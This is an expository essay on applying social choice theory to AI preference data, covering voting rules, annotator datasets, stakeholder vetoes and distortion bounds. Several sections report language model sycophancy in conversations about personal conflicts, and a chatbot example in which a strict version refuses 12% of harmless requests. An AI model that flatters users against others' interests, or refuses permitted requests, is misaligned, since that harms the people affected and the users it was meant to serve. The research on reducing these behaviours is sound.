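| Original rankings | A 7, B 2, C 6 | A 8, B 2, C 5 | A | B |
| After the switches | A 2, B 7, C 6 | A 3, B 7, C 5 | B | A |

The two rules exchange winners. The Borda rule and pairwise majorities favour C both times, because they need only the totals.

*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) characterises the scoring rules that a group can compute by asking each voter about only some of the options. The plurality rule, which picks the option that the most voters rank first, is not one of them, even if each voter is asked about all but one of the options. Collecting more comparisons therefore won't let a company apply the plurality rule to model outputs, unless each annotator compares every pair and the company keeps each annotator's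 answers together so that it can rebuild their ranking.

If the whole slate contains only two responses, both counts are majority voting, so the company has no decision to make between them.

### What preference datasets record

*ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, one of the more detailed datasets, which contains 10,461 pairs of responses. Two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair, and the records show which of the 227 annotators made each judgment. But annotators compared only two responses at a time.

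Other datasets keep less information about individuals. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the PRISM dataset assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same responses. HelpSteer2 publishes combined scores for each response without annotator identities. *Whose Gold?* reports that few datasets keep several people's separate judgments of the same item. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two judgments per comparison, so it had to discard most of one dataset, where most comparisons had a label from only one person.

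Some datasets give annotators larger sets of responses to compare. In *IndoPref* (2025), two groups of Indonesian speakers judged five responses to each prompt and picked one favourite, so we can count first places but not last places. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 people in five countries to rank responses by their own preferences for its Community Alignment dataset. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) records an average of 1.05 accepted and 2.32 rejected responses per prompt. We can usually identify the favourite from such data, but not the worst of the rejected responses. The favourite is also weak evidence about the models, since an expert wrote the accepted response in 91% of the dataset's preference pairs.

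| What each annotator reports | Is their first place known? | Is their last place known? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of two responses | Only within the pair | Only within the pair | MultiPref |
| One favourite from the slate | Yes | No | IndoPref |
| A ranking of the slate | Yes | Yes | Community Alignment |
| Which responses are acceptable | If they accept exactly one | If they reject exactly one | *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* |

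Voting theorists treat a missing answer as a set of possibilities. *Computing the Extremal Possible Ranks with Incomplete Preferences* (2020) defines a completion as an extension of each person's incomplete ranking to a full one. An option may do well in some completions and badly in others. If the fifteen annotators reported only their favourites, A could have from 0 to 8 last places, B from 0 to 13 and C from 0 to 9, so any of the three could win under the least-unhappiness rule.

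### Scoring responses that nobody has ranked

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes how human feedback differs from an election. Voters choose from a fixed list of candidates and usually rank all of them, while evaluators see only a few samples from an endless range of possible responses, and a given kind of evaluator may never see a given response. An election also ends with a winner, while human feedback has to produce a reward function that can score new responses.

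Scoring new responses is a serious problem for both counts, because a response places first or last only within its slate. B placed last twice against A and C, but we can't infer from that how it would do against D. Dai and Fleisig treat a prompt and its response together as one option, since a reward model has to score all such pairs on a single scale, but no annotator has ranked responses to different prompts, such as a recipe and a poem, against each other.

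Some axioms carry over to this setting better than others. Dai and Fleisig see no clear way to translate the requirement that a majority's favourite must win, because the aim is no longer to pick a winner. Unanimity can be modified to require that, if everyone values x above y by more than some margin, the reward for x exceeds the reward for y by more than that margin.

Their version of Condorcet consistency is less faithful to the original, because it requires the reward function to follow the population's average strength of preference instead of the number of people on each side. In the earlier recipe example, it would favour the plain recipe, although fourteen of the fifteen annotators prefer the one with peanuts. This condition is utilitarian, and it requires comparisons of strength that rankings can't provide.

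### Few annotators and inconsistent answers

Even complete rankings are unreliable when few people give them. If the company draws three of the fifteen annotators at random, counting first places picks A alone 45% of the time and C alone 34% of the time, and all three responses tie 18% of the time. Counting last places does somewhat better, picking B alone 48% of the time and including B in a tie another 32%. But it always produces a tie when there are at least two more responses than annotators.

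Annotators also disagree often. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs when they could also declare a tie, compared with the 60% to 75% that the paper cites. In *Whose Gold?*, two separate pools of annotators judged the same items, and the majority label reversed between pools on 29.8% of them. Both pools still ranked six language models in the same order, probably because many reversals cancelled out. The same amount of disturbance would have an 86% chance of changing a ranking of ten models.

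Some of this disagreement is error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments after three days and chose the same side in only 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Suppose each person has a settled preference and reports it correctly with probability q each time. Two answers from the same person then match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.68 when q = 0.8. Under this simple model, one answer in five is a mistake, and two people with the same preferences would also match only 68% of the time.

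Error alone could therefore produce agreement rates in the range that *TaP* cites. But the sample was small, and the task was unusual because participants judged how well a model used what it remembered about its user. Some may have changed their minds. Because consistency was low among mild preferences, the researchers tested reward models only on pairs where people had called one response much better. That is sensible for measuring accuracy, but a company that did the same before voting would exclude people with mild preferences.

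Errors are especially a problem when counting last places, because a careless last place counts as much as a sincere one. Repeating questions can separate error from disagreement, but few datasets include repeats.

Anonymity gives equal weight to everyone the company asks, but it doesn't count people the company leaves out. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023), an early application of Arrow's theorem to human feedback, reports that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. It also reports that OpenAI, when training GPT-4, used only annotators who agreed with its researchers' preferences. Selecting annotators this way removes disagreement before any rankings are combined.

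Mishra called on developers to publish their voting rules so that outsiders could audit their models. That would help, but an auditor checking a count of first or last places would also need the individual rankings, because different sets of rankings can have the same pooled totals but different winners.

The slate can also hide disagreement. The model usually writes the responses, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that existing ways of collecting data can't teach a model certain preferences. For example, if all the responses have the same cheerful tone, no ranking of them will show that some annotators dislike it. And the least-unhappiness rule returns a response even if every annotator finds the whole slate unacceptable. The company has to ask annotators which responses they accept to find that out.

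### Responses that people accept but that never win

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked twenty people in Malaysia to judge whether language model responses were acceptable and to give reasons. The 107 prompts covered divisive local subjects such as religion and language policy, and each had three responses from different models. Three participants judged each response.

At least two responses had majority support on 85 of the 107 prompts (79%). On those prompts, a procedure that keeps only the most widely accepted response would discard another that most participants also accepted. The paper gives the example of the year Malaysia became independent. Both 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, can be reasonable answers.

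The 79% figure is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of being accepted by at least two of the three participants, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they accepted responses deliberately. Two of them, for example, accepted a response about solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle against career obligations.

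Choosing one winner also exaggerated the differences between responses. The response labelled A won on 57 prompts and C on 14, but a majority supported A on 79 prompts and C on 73. Ties may explain part of A's lead, since 44 prompts had no unique winner and the researchers had to break those ties somehow.

Chua and colleagues' data also show how many responses each participant accepted, which a ranking would have concealed. In 26% of the 321 sets of judgments, the participant accepted all three responses, so a count of last places would have recorded an objection to a response the participant accepted. In another 2%, the participant rejected all three, and the count would have recorded only one of those objections. The participant accepted exactly two responses in 44% of sets, so the rejected one must rank last, and exactly one in 28%, so the accepted one must rank first.

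The study is small, and Chua and colleagues don't claim that it represents Malaysia, but it shows that forcing people to choose can produce a winner they would not have insisted on.

### Simulated stakeholders with vetoes

In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use acceptance and rejection to train a model, to try to reduce sycophancy in conversations about personal conflicts. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to side with the user. An annotator who judges only from the user's point of view may reward it, even if the advice harms somebody else.

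Their method, Pluralistic Preference Optimization, has no human annotators. A frozen copy of the model plays the people whom the advice would affect.

1. The frozen copy lists people with an interest in the conflict and keeps the three most relevant.
2. The model in training writes ten responses. It writes some as usual and others from a stakeholder's point of view or after retelling the story from another person's perspective, because it would otherwise side with the user too often.
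3. The frozen copy classifies each response as endorsing or challenging the user. It then simulates the three stakeholders and the user, each of whom accepts or vetoes that stance.
4. The method pairs responses that all four accept with responses that at least one vetoes, and trains the model to prefer the accepted ones.

The model goes through this process three times. A further round teaches it to answer as an assistant, because it sometimes starts to speak as one of the people in the story.

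Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four fairly small models (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4, Llama 3.1 8B and Granite-4.1-8B). Another language model judged the answers. The average results are below, and the target in each row is zero.

| Measure of sycophancy | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gap from the human endorsement rate on general advice | 17.8% | 8.0% |
| Endorses a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
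| Clears a person whom Reddit users blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both sides when each tells the story | 62.9% | 26.6% |

The simulated vetoes seem to be essential. When Qwen3-8B labeled its own preferences without stakeholders and everything else stayed the same, it endorsed users on general advice 88.9% of the time, slightly more than the 82.6% before training. With stakeholders, the rate fell to 48.6%, close to the human rate of 49.6%.

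That match is close partly because the researchers tuned the method on separate general-advice questions until the model's rate matched the human one. The rate fell with each round, from 83% to 70% to 45%, and they suspect that more rounds would push it further below the human rate. The trained model also blamed innocent people more often in the Reddit test, although its overall accuracy improved.

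In a sample from the first round of training on general advice, 84.8% of the responses that endorsed the user and 83.7% of those that challenged the user received a veto from at least one of the four simulated stakeholders. In the third round, the figures were 74.8% and 67.8%. If the four judged independently and were equally strict, each would have to veto only about 38% of responses to produce the first-round rates.

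Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the similar rates as evidence that the stakeholders don't simply veto every endorsement. But this similarity also makes it harder to explain why training makes the model so much more critical. The explanation may depend on which responses the stakeholders veto for a particular prompt, which the overall rates don't show.

The method only partly resembles the least-unhappiness rule. If at least one response has no vetoes, both the method and a count of vetoes favour exactly the responses with none. If every response has a veto, the count still identifies the one with the fewest, but the method cannot distinguish between the responses because it treats one veto the same as four. This happened with Llama 3.1 8B, whose simulated stakeholders vetoed everything until the researchers changed the settings. It would also happen with the fifteen annotators if each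 vetoed their last choice, since at least two annotators ranked each response last.

A veto also doesn't depend on which other responses are available, as a last-place ranking does. A stakeholder can veto all ten responses or none, and adding a worse response doesn't make the others more acceptable. The method therefore avoids this problem with the least-unhappiness rule, but it requires each stakeholder to say which responses are unacceptable.

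### Lotteries that the fewest stakeholders reject

When no option satisfies everyone, we can still choose the one that the fewest people reject. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) applies this idea to a company that can send each conversation to a randomly chosen version of its chatbot. In the paper's example, a strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts and refuses 12% of harmless requests. For a lenient version, these rates are 1% and 2%, respectively.

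| Stakeholder | Requirement | Share of conversations for the strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | At most 0.5% harmful replies | At least 62.5% |
| Hospital | At most 9% refusals | At most 70% |
| Regulator | At most 0.3% harmful replies | At least 87.5% |

A mixture that is two-thirds strict satisfies both the safety team and the hospital, which neither version does alone. No such mixture also satisfies the regulator. A strict share between 62.5% and 70% fails only the regulator, and a strict share of 87.5% or more fails only the hospital. Counting unsatisfied stakeholders doesn't settle which range is better, because the count doesn't measure whether the regulator's complaint is more serious than the hospital's.

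In general, stakeholder i assigns a score uᵢ(j) to each version j and accepts a mixture with probabilities xⱼ if

Σ xⱼuᵢ(j) ≥ τᵢ,

where the sum covers all the versions and τᵢ is the stakeholder's threshold. The company looks for the mixture that the fewest stakeholders reject. If we multiply one stakeholder's scores and threshold by the same positive number, or add the same constant to both, that stakeholder accepts the same mixtures as before. The method therefore compares no welfare between people. It gets around the limits of rankings by asking each stakeholder for a threshold, which a ranking doesn't contain.

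The company may not know the scores or thresholds, since a customer may keep its test data private. It can then only propose a mixture and ask whether the stakeholder accepts it. In an earlier paper, Choo and colleagues used such questions to look for a mixture that everyone accepts, but one demanding stakeholder can make it impossible to find one.

Teh and Goldberg prove that, even if the company knows every requirement, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the minimum number of rejections in every case, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. When the number of versions is small and fixed, an efficient algorithm finds the exact minimum.

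Their results about whom to ask are more useful in practice. Suppose the company has at least three versions and always consults the same K of its n stakeholders. Those K may accept any mixture of versions 1 and 2. If the company chooses version 1, everyone else may accept only version 2; otherwise, they may accept only version 1. Then n − K stakeholders reject the company's choice, however many questions it asks the K, although all n would have accepted a single version.

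Choosing stakeholders at random avoids this problem. If the company asks k of them and minimises rejections in the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of all stakeholders who reject its choice exceeds the minimum by at most

8√((m log(2ek/m) + log(8/δ))/k),

where m is the number of versions and k is at least m. The number of stakeholders n doesn't appear, so a company with a million customers needs no larger a sample than one with a thousand. For small samples the bound is too loose to be useful, but in simulations with 500 stakeholders and three versions, asking 120 led to only about 1.5 percentage points more rejections than the minimum.

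### Should stakeholders have a veto?

The case for a veto is strongest when some outputs are much worse than others for the people they affect. Most users may like advice that endorses lying to a spouse, but the spouse is not among the annotators. A veto lets one person block such a response without persuading a majority or proving how strongly they feel.

Critics worry that vetoes favour bland responses, because a response that takes no position gives people less to object to. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on users who stated an intention to cause harm, it took an explicit stance in 16% of its responses before training and 86% after training with vetoes. A version trained to be neutral took one in under 1%, and often comforted the user without addressing the harm. Most stakeholders would object to harmful plans, however, so this test is easier than a political question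 on which any clear answer offends somebody. Chua and colleagues found that language models sometimes hedged on sensitive subjects even when the researchers wanted contrasting answers.

Mistakes are a greater problem when a single veto is enough to reject a response. If each of four people wrongly vetoes an acceptable response 20% of the time, it passes only 41% of the time, and with fifteen people it passes less than 4% of the time. Mistakes matter much less when vetoes are counted, since a few random ones rarely change which response has the fewest. This is a good reason to count vetoes instead of requiring everyone's approval, except when one sincere objection ought to be final.

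Stakeholders can also exaggerate. Dai and Fleisig are less concerned about strategic behaviour when there are very many possible responses and the result is a score. A paid annotator who judges a few pairs probably has little to gain by exaggerating, but a regulator or a large customer may have a lot. In the chatbot example, the safety team could raise the minimum strict share from 62.5% to 68.75% by claiming a limit of 0.45%, and the hospital would still accept the result. But exaggeration can backfire. If the hospital claimed a limit of 5%, no mixture could satisfy both it and the safety team, and the company would minimise rejections by ignoring the hospital.

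Giving people rights over particular choices can rule out every option. Amartya Sen proved that no procedure can handle all possible rankings, respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide one pair of options. Mishra applies this theorem to three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. The requirements don't conflict with the rankings in Mishra's example, but changing one ranking creates a conflict. Suppose Ann ranks complicated > fascist > not fascist and Ben ranks fascist > not fascist > complicated. If Ann may decide between "complicated" and "fascist", she rules out "fascist". If Ben may decide between "not fascist" and "complicated", he rules out "complicated". Both prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", so unanimity rules out "not fascist", the only remaining statement.

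The choice of stakeholders can affect the result as much as the rule for combining their rankings. In one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' examples, a researcher asks whether a language model can write their conference reviews. The frozen model suggests ten stakeholders and keeps the papers' authors, the area chair who oversees the reviews, and the researcher's partner. Replacing the partner with a reader who relies on the published papers could change which responses are acceptable. When every stakeholder has a decisive veto, adding one can reduce the number of acceptable responses but never increase it. When the company counts rejections, splitting the hospital into two branches would give it two rejections to the regulator's one and break the tie in its favour.

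The instructions for adapting Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method to other models suggest removing the user's veto if it blocks almost every critical response. This fits the goal of reducing sycophancy, but it also lets developers change who has a say after seeing how the stakeholders vote. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated stakeholders may reflect stereotypes. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn against treating invented personas as measurements of real populations. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose an answer. A model that reverses the two figures is wrong about both groups but still gets the overall average of 50% right.

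A company that wants to use vetoes should therefore decide who may cast them before it sees any responses, and choose at random among the people the responses affect.

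## How much welfare each rule can lose

For the fifteen annotators, different rules chose each of the three responses, and the rankings don't show which response has the largest total welfare. We can still ask how bad each choice might be. Suppose people's utilities exist and can be compared, but the group sees only rankings. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total welfare and the welfare the rule delivers, over all utilities consistent with the rankings. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced the measure in 2006. If W(x) is the sum of everyone's utilities for x, and the rule chooses w, the ratio is

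(max over y of W(y)) / W(w).

The ratio is bounded only if something restricts the utilities, as the triangle inequality does for metric distortion. The older approach, which *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) surveys, requires each person's utilities to be nonnegative and add up to 1, so everyone has the same total utility across the options.

### Worst cases for the fifteen annotators

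The greatest-happiness rule chooses A. That choice does worst when the seven annotators who rank A first hardly care which response is chosen and get 1/3 from each. The six whose favourite is C get 1 from it and nothing from the others, and the two who rank B>C>A get 1/2 from B and 1/2 from C. (Equal utilities here stand for tiny differences in the direction of the ranking.) C's total is then 28/3, which is 4 times A's total of 7/3 and the largest ratio possible with these rankings.

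| Response | Chosen by | Smallest possible total | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Greatest-happiness rule | 7/3 | 4 |
| C | Borda rule, pairwise majorities | 2 | 4.5 |
| B | Least-unhappiness rule | 2/3 | 11.5 |

An option's smallest possible total welfare depends only on how many people rank it first. A person's favourite among m options is worth at least 1/m to them, but their second choice may be worth nothing. Eleven annotators rank B second, but this doesn't guarantee it any welfare.

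In the worst case, a lottery does better than any fixed choice here. The three totals always add up to 15, so a response picked at random has an average total of 5. No response can have a total above 29/3, so the best total is at most about 1.93 times the lottery's average.

### Bounds for exact rankings

The greatest-happiness rule has a distortion of at most m². The winner has at least n/m first places, each worth at least 1/m, so its total welfare is at least n/m², and no option's total can exceed n. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives a more exact order for the bound, m times the smaller of n and m.

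No deterministic rule can do better than order m² when there are enough people. Suppose nine people each have a different favourite among nine options, and all of them rank a tenth option, t, second. If the rule picks t, it may pick an option worth nothing, because everyone may value only their favourite. If it picks one of the nine favourites, the person who favours it may get 0.1 from every option, while the other eight each get 1/2 from their own favourite and 1/2 from t. The winner's total is then 0.1 and t's is 4.1, a ratio of 41.

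There is no upper limit on how much welfare can be lost under the Borda rule, the least-unhappiness rule or any rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner. One profile with three people shows this for all of them. If the rankings are x>y>z>w, z>y>w>x and w>y>x>z, then y has the highest Borda score, is the only option nobody ranks last, and beats every other option by two votes to one, so all these rules choose y. But if each person values only their favourite, y's total is 0 and each of the others has a total of 1.

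The least-unhappiness rule can fail like this even when people hardly disagree. If fourteen people rank A>B>C and one ranks C>B>A, B wins because nobody ranks it last. But nobody ranks it first either. Each person's utilities add up to 1, and all of that may come from their first choice. B would then be worth nothing to anyone, while A would be worth a total of 14. The Borda rule would choose A.

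Rules that use chance can reduce the worst-case welfare loss to order √m, the best possible, where m is the number of options. With a hundred options, √m is 10 and m² is 10,000, although the exact bounds also include constants.

These results favour the plurality rule, which counts only first places, over the Borda rule and pairwise majorities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025, *Distortion of AI Alignment*) see this as a drawback of the measure, since social choice theorists widely disregard the plurality rule. In the three-person example, most people would probably call y a sensible compromise. The measure penalises y because even exact rankings are consistent with all three people finding their second choice worthless.

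### What mistakes reveal, and what they hide

Real annotators make mistakes, and these contain some information about strength of preference. Someone who is nearly indifferent picks the worse response almost as often as the better one, but someone with a strong preference rarely does. Gölz and colleagues assume that person i chooses x over y with probability

σ(η(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))),

where utilities lie between 0 and 1 and no longer have to add up to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with separate utilities for each person. The sharpness η is the same for everyone, and a higher value means fewer mistakes.

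If a company could ask one person the same question many times and get independent answers, it could work out the difference between that person's utilities for the two responses. When it asks each person only once, it learns only the win rate, the share of people who choose x. Two populations can have the same win rate but different total utilities. In the table below, η is about 2.2, so a person who gets a utility of 1 from one response and 0 from the other picks the better one 90% of the time.

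| Population | Share of people | Utility of x | Utility of y | Chance of choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| | 80% | 0 | 0.185 | 40% |
| Second | 20% | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| | 80% | 0.185 | 0 | 60% |

The win rate is 50% in both populations. For every hundred people, total welfare is 20 under x and 14.8 under y in the first population, and the totals are reversed in the second. More annotators wouldn't help distinguish the two populations if each still answered only once.

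The problem arises because the curve σ flattens. The minority's stake is 5.4 times as large as a majority member's, but it moves the chance of choosing x only four times as far from 50%. Halpern and colleagues explain that some pair of populations will cause this problem unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the difference in utility. If it did, the average difference could be calculated from the average win rate.

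### Reward models and Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues turn this example into a lower bound on distortion. They give one special response among many a utility of 1 for a small minority and 0 for everyone else. The majority gets a tiny utility from each of the other responses. The groups' sizes make every win rate exactly 50%, so the data don't show which response is special. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a ratio below

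D = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

when there are many responses. For large η, D is about η/2.

Nash learning, which trains a model not to lose on average to any alternative, achieves this bound. Write U(x) for the average utility of x and p(x, y) for the share of people who choose x over y. The proof uses the inequality

p(x, y) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · (U(x) − U(y)/D).

To see why the inequality holds, suppose one person gets d more utility from x than from y. The steepest slope of the curve is η/4, so their chance of choosing x exceeds ½ by at most ηd/4. If they instead get d more from y, their chance of choosing x falls below ½ by at least ηd/4D, because the curve lies above the straight line between its values at differences of 0 and 1. Averaging over everyone gives the inequality. Now let x be a response drawn from the Nash-trained model and y the best available response. The left side can't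 be negative on average, because people choose the model's response over y at least half the time, so U(y) is at most D times the model's average utility.

Training with a reward model does worse. In the ideal case it selects the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its worst-case ratio is at least about η for large η and at most D², which is of order η². *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowers the upper bound for the Borda rule to 2D, or about η for large η. The proof is for noisy full rankings, but these give the same win rates as noisy pairwise comparisons, so the bound should also hold for a reward model fitted to enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. D² is still the smaller bound when η is below about 3.8.

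In practice nobody knows η. The next table translates it into how reliably people notice the largest possible difference in utility.

| Chance of picking the better response at a difference of 1 | η | Worst case for Nash learning | Smaller upper bound for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 6.92 |

The same bounds apply to public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena shows users answers from two anonymous language models and fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices. A lower-ranked model could therefore be about η times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues add that the gap could be even larger because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

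### Is reward-model training "a decent utilitarian aligner"?

These bounds assume no limit on how far training can move the language model from the original model. Developers usually set such a limit, and Gölz and colleagues show that reward-model training can then lose welfare by a factor that grows exponentially with η. The guarantee for Nash learning stays at D.

Their construction has three responses. With η = 10, it could look like this.

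| Group | Share of people | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose c appears in nearly all the comparisons, so the rewards of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Out of 10,000 comparisons with c, b wins about 2.5 and a wins about 2.2, so b gets a slightly higher reward. But a's average utility is about 0.1, 500 times b's.

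This would not matter if training could move the model to c, which has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. But suppose the original model writes a and b equally often and almost never writes c. If the limit on drift is just loose enough for the model to stop writing one of the two, training makes it write b almost every time. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares a and b directly, and 73% of people choose a.

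In reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that such losses come from a mismatch between the original model's responses and those in the comparison data, not from reward-model training itself. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply studies a version of the method that caps the rewards. If the two sets of responses have the same distribution, the distortion is at most of order η, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. Otherwise, in a representative case, it is of order ηB, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between any response's frequency under the original model and its frequency in the comparisons.

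The results are compatible because the mismatch in the example is extreme. If the original model wrote c even once in a million responses, the same limit on drift would let training raise c's share to about 7%, and the loss would fall from a factor of 500 to about 1.15. According to the paper's lay summary, the loss is fairly moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

A company therefore has more reason to worry if it reuses comparisons of other models' responses, because the two distributions may be far apart. Nash learning has the safer guarantee in that case. The distributions should be close if annotators compare responses from the model that the company is about to train.

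### Noisy rankings change which rules look best

Alipour and Goyal extend the analysis to full rankings. They use the Luce model described earlier and give each option a weight of e^(ηu), where u is the person's utility for it. Comparisons between any two options then follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The table below compares their bounds, and those of Gölz and colleagues, with the earlier bounds for exact rankings.

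| Rule | Exact rankings, utilities that add up to 1 | Noisy rankings, utilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest-happiness rule | Order m² | At least about half of m or e^η, whichever is smaller |
| Least-unhappiness rule | No limit | At least order η log m |
| Borda rule | No limit | At most 2D |
| Copeland rule | No limit | At most 2D |
| Plurality Veto | No limit | At least (η log m)/6 |
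| Maximal lottery | No limit | D |

The Borda and Copeland rules do much better when rankings are noisy, because noise rules out their worst cases. With exact rankings, everyone can rank an option second and still find it worthless. With noisy rankings, a worthless option would often rank below other worthless options, so an option that regularly ranks above them must be worth something. The bounds on welfare loss for these two rules also don't depend on the number of options.

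The greatest-happiness rule still suffers from split votes. Suppose a language model writes 1,001 responses. For 499 of every 500 people, the first 1,000 are worth 1 each and the last is worth 0. For the remaining person, these values are reversed. With η = 10, the last response gets about 0.19% of first places and each of the others gets about 0.10%. The last response wins, although any of the others would produce 499 times as much welfare.

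The least-unhappiness rule has the opposite problem. Suppose one response is worth 1 to half the people and nothing to the other half, a second is worth 0.011 to everyone, and 998 more are worthless. With η = 10, the half who get nothing from the first response rank it last about once in a thousand rankings, as often as any worthless one, so it gets about 0.05% of all last places. The second response gets only about 0.047%, because with so many worthless rivals, even a slight advantage over them makes it noticeably less likely to be ranked last. It therefore wins, although the first response has about 45 times its welfare. As the number of worthless responses grows, the second response can be worth less and less and still win.

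Plurality Veto has a similar weakness, because it severely penalises options near the bottom of people's rankings. The guarantee that its metric distortion is at most 3 fails when votes are noisy, and the bound then grows with the number of options, according to *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024). Even with exact rankings, its distortion has no limit when each person's utilities add up to 1, because an option that only one person ranks first can win if two large groups veto each other's favourites.

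Alipour and Goyal also show that discarding the exact size of majorities increases the distortion of deterministic rules. Any deterministic rule that rounds majorities to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5η/8 for large η, compared with η/2 for the maximal lottery.

### Measured losses and groups of users

Real preferences rarely cause as much welfare loss as the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion directly with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the rescaled ratings as utilities and gave each training method one error-free simulated comparison per person. They calculated the loss for six overlapping groups, including some defined by age or coffee expertise, and averaged the worst group's loss over many runs.

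| Method | Average distortion for the worst-off group |
|---|---|
| Separate lotteries for different groups | 1.08 |
| A random coffee, without training | 1.12 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 |

Without mistakes, η is infinite and the theorems give no guarantee, yet the losses were small. This is partly because the design limited how far each lottery could move from the random choice, so no lottery could serve any one coffee more than about 73% of the time. The benchmark had the same limit.

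Nash learning raised the average welfare of the whole population but lowered it for several groups, which is why the worst-off group did worse than with a coffee chosen at random. The method that uses separate lotteries has the same worst-case factor D as Nash learning, but for every group at once. It can also beat any method that uses one lottery for everyone. If half the users value only x and half value only y, one shared lottery delivers an average of ½, but separate lotteries can deliver 1 if the model can identify each user's group. This requires giving different users different answers, which a company may be able to do but an electorate choosing one president can't.

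### What richer questions can tell

One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between x and y from one that is evenly split between strong supporters of each, but the company can tell them apart by asking each person the same question twice. If strong supporters choose their side 90% of the time and mistakes are independent, a person's two answers match 50% of the time in the indifferent population and 82% of the time in the split one.

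Asking each person about the same pair twice still can't distinguish the 20%–80% populations described earlier, because in both, 29% of people choose x twice and 29% choose y twice. A third answer would distinguish them, since 19.7% of the first population and 17.3% of the second would choose x all three times. Gölz and colleagues find that even with several comparisons per person, D remains a lower bound for every rule that gives a probability of at most 1/m to an option that loses to every other option by a majority. These rules include the Borda rule and maximal lotteries, so collecting more answers helps only if the company also changes how it uses them.

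Methods that make good use of the second answer assume some structure in people's preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results by Chidambaram and coauthors and by Ge and coauthors that assume a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of known features. Two comparisons then reveal which preferences tend to occur in the same person, for example whether people who like short responses also like formal ones. With some further conditions, they identify the whole distribution of preferences. The company could then maximise total utility or pursue another goal, such as avoiding responses that divide people.

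Halpern and colleagues also report that asking people to pick the best of three responses gives essentially complete information in another model of hidden utilities, again under structural conditions. Response times are a third possibility, because people may decide faster when their preference is strong. Measuring them requires no extra questions, but the company would have to separate this effect from the effects of reading speed and response length.

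*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company knew each person's feature weights, maximising total welfare would become a linear optimisation problem, in which the target is a weighted average of everyone's preferences. The paper cites a theorem by Harsanyi to justify adding up utilities. Under its assumptions, a social preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine how much each person's utilities should count.

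### Does distortion assume what rankings leave out?

A critic can object that distortion adds up people's utilities, which rules based on rankings were meant to avoid. Adding utilities requires a common unit, and taking a ratio of the totals also requires a meaningful zero. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) point out in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that adding a constant to the totals changes the ratio between any option and the best one. If each of the fifteen annotators got 1 more unit of utility from every response, the worst-case ratio for A above would fall from 4 to 1.4, although nobody's preferences would have changed.

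Using noisy answers still requires comparing strength of preference between people. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the product of η and the difference in utility, so someone who makes few mistakes may have strong preferences or may be careful. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same η, which treats equally reliable choices as equally strong preferences. If careless annotators make mistakes regardless of the difference in utility, the guarantees no longer hold.

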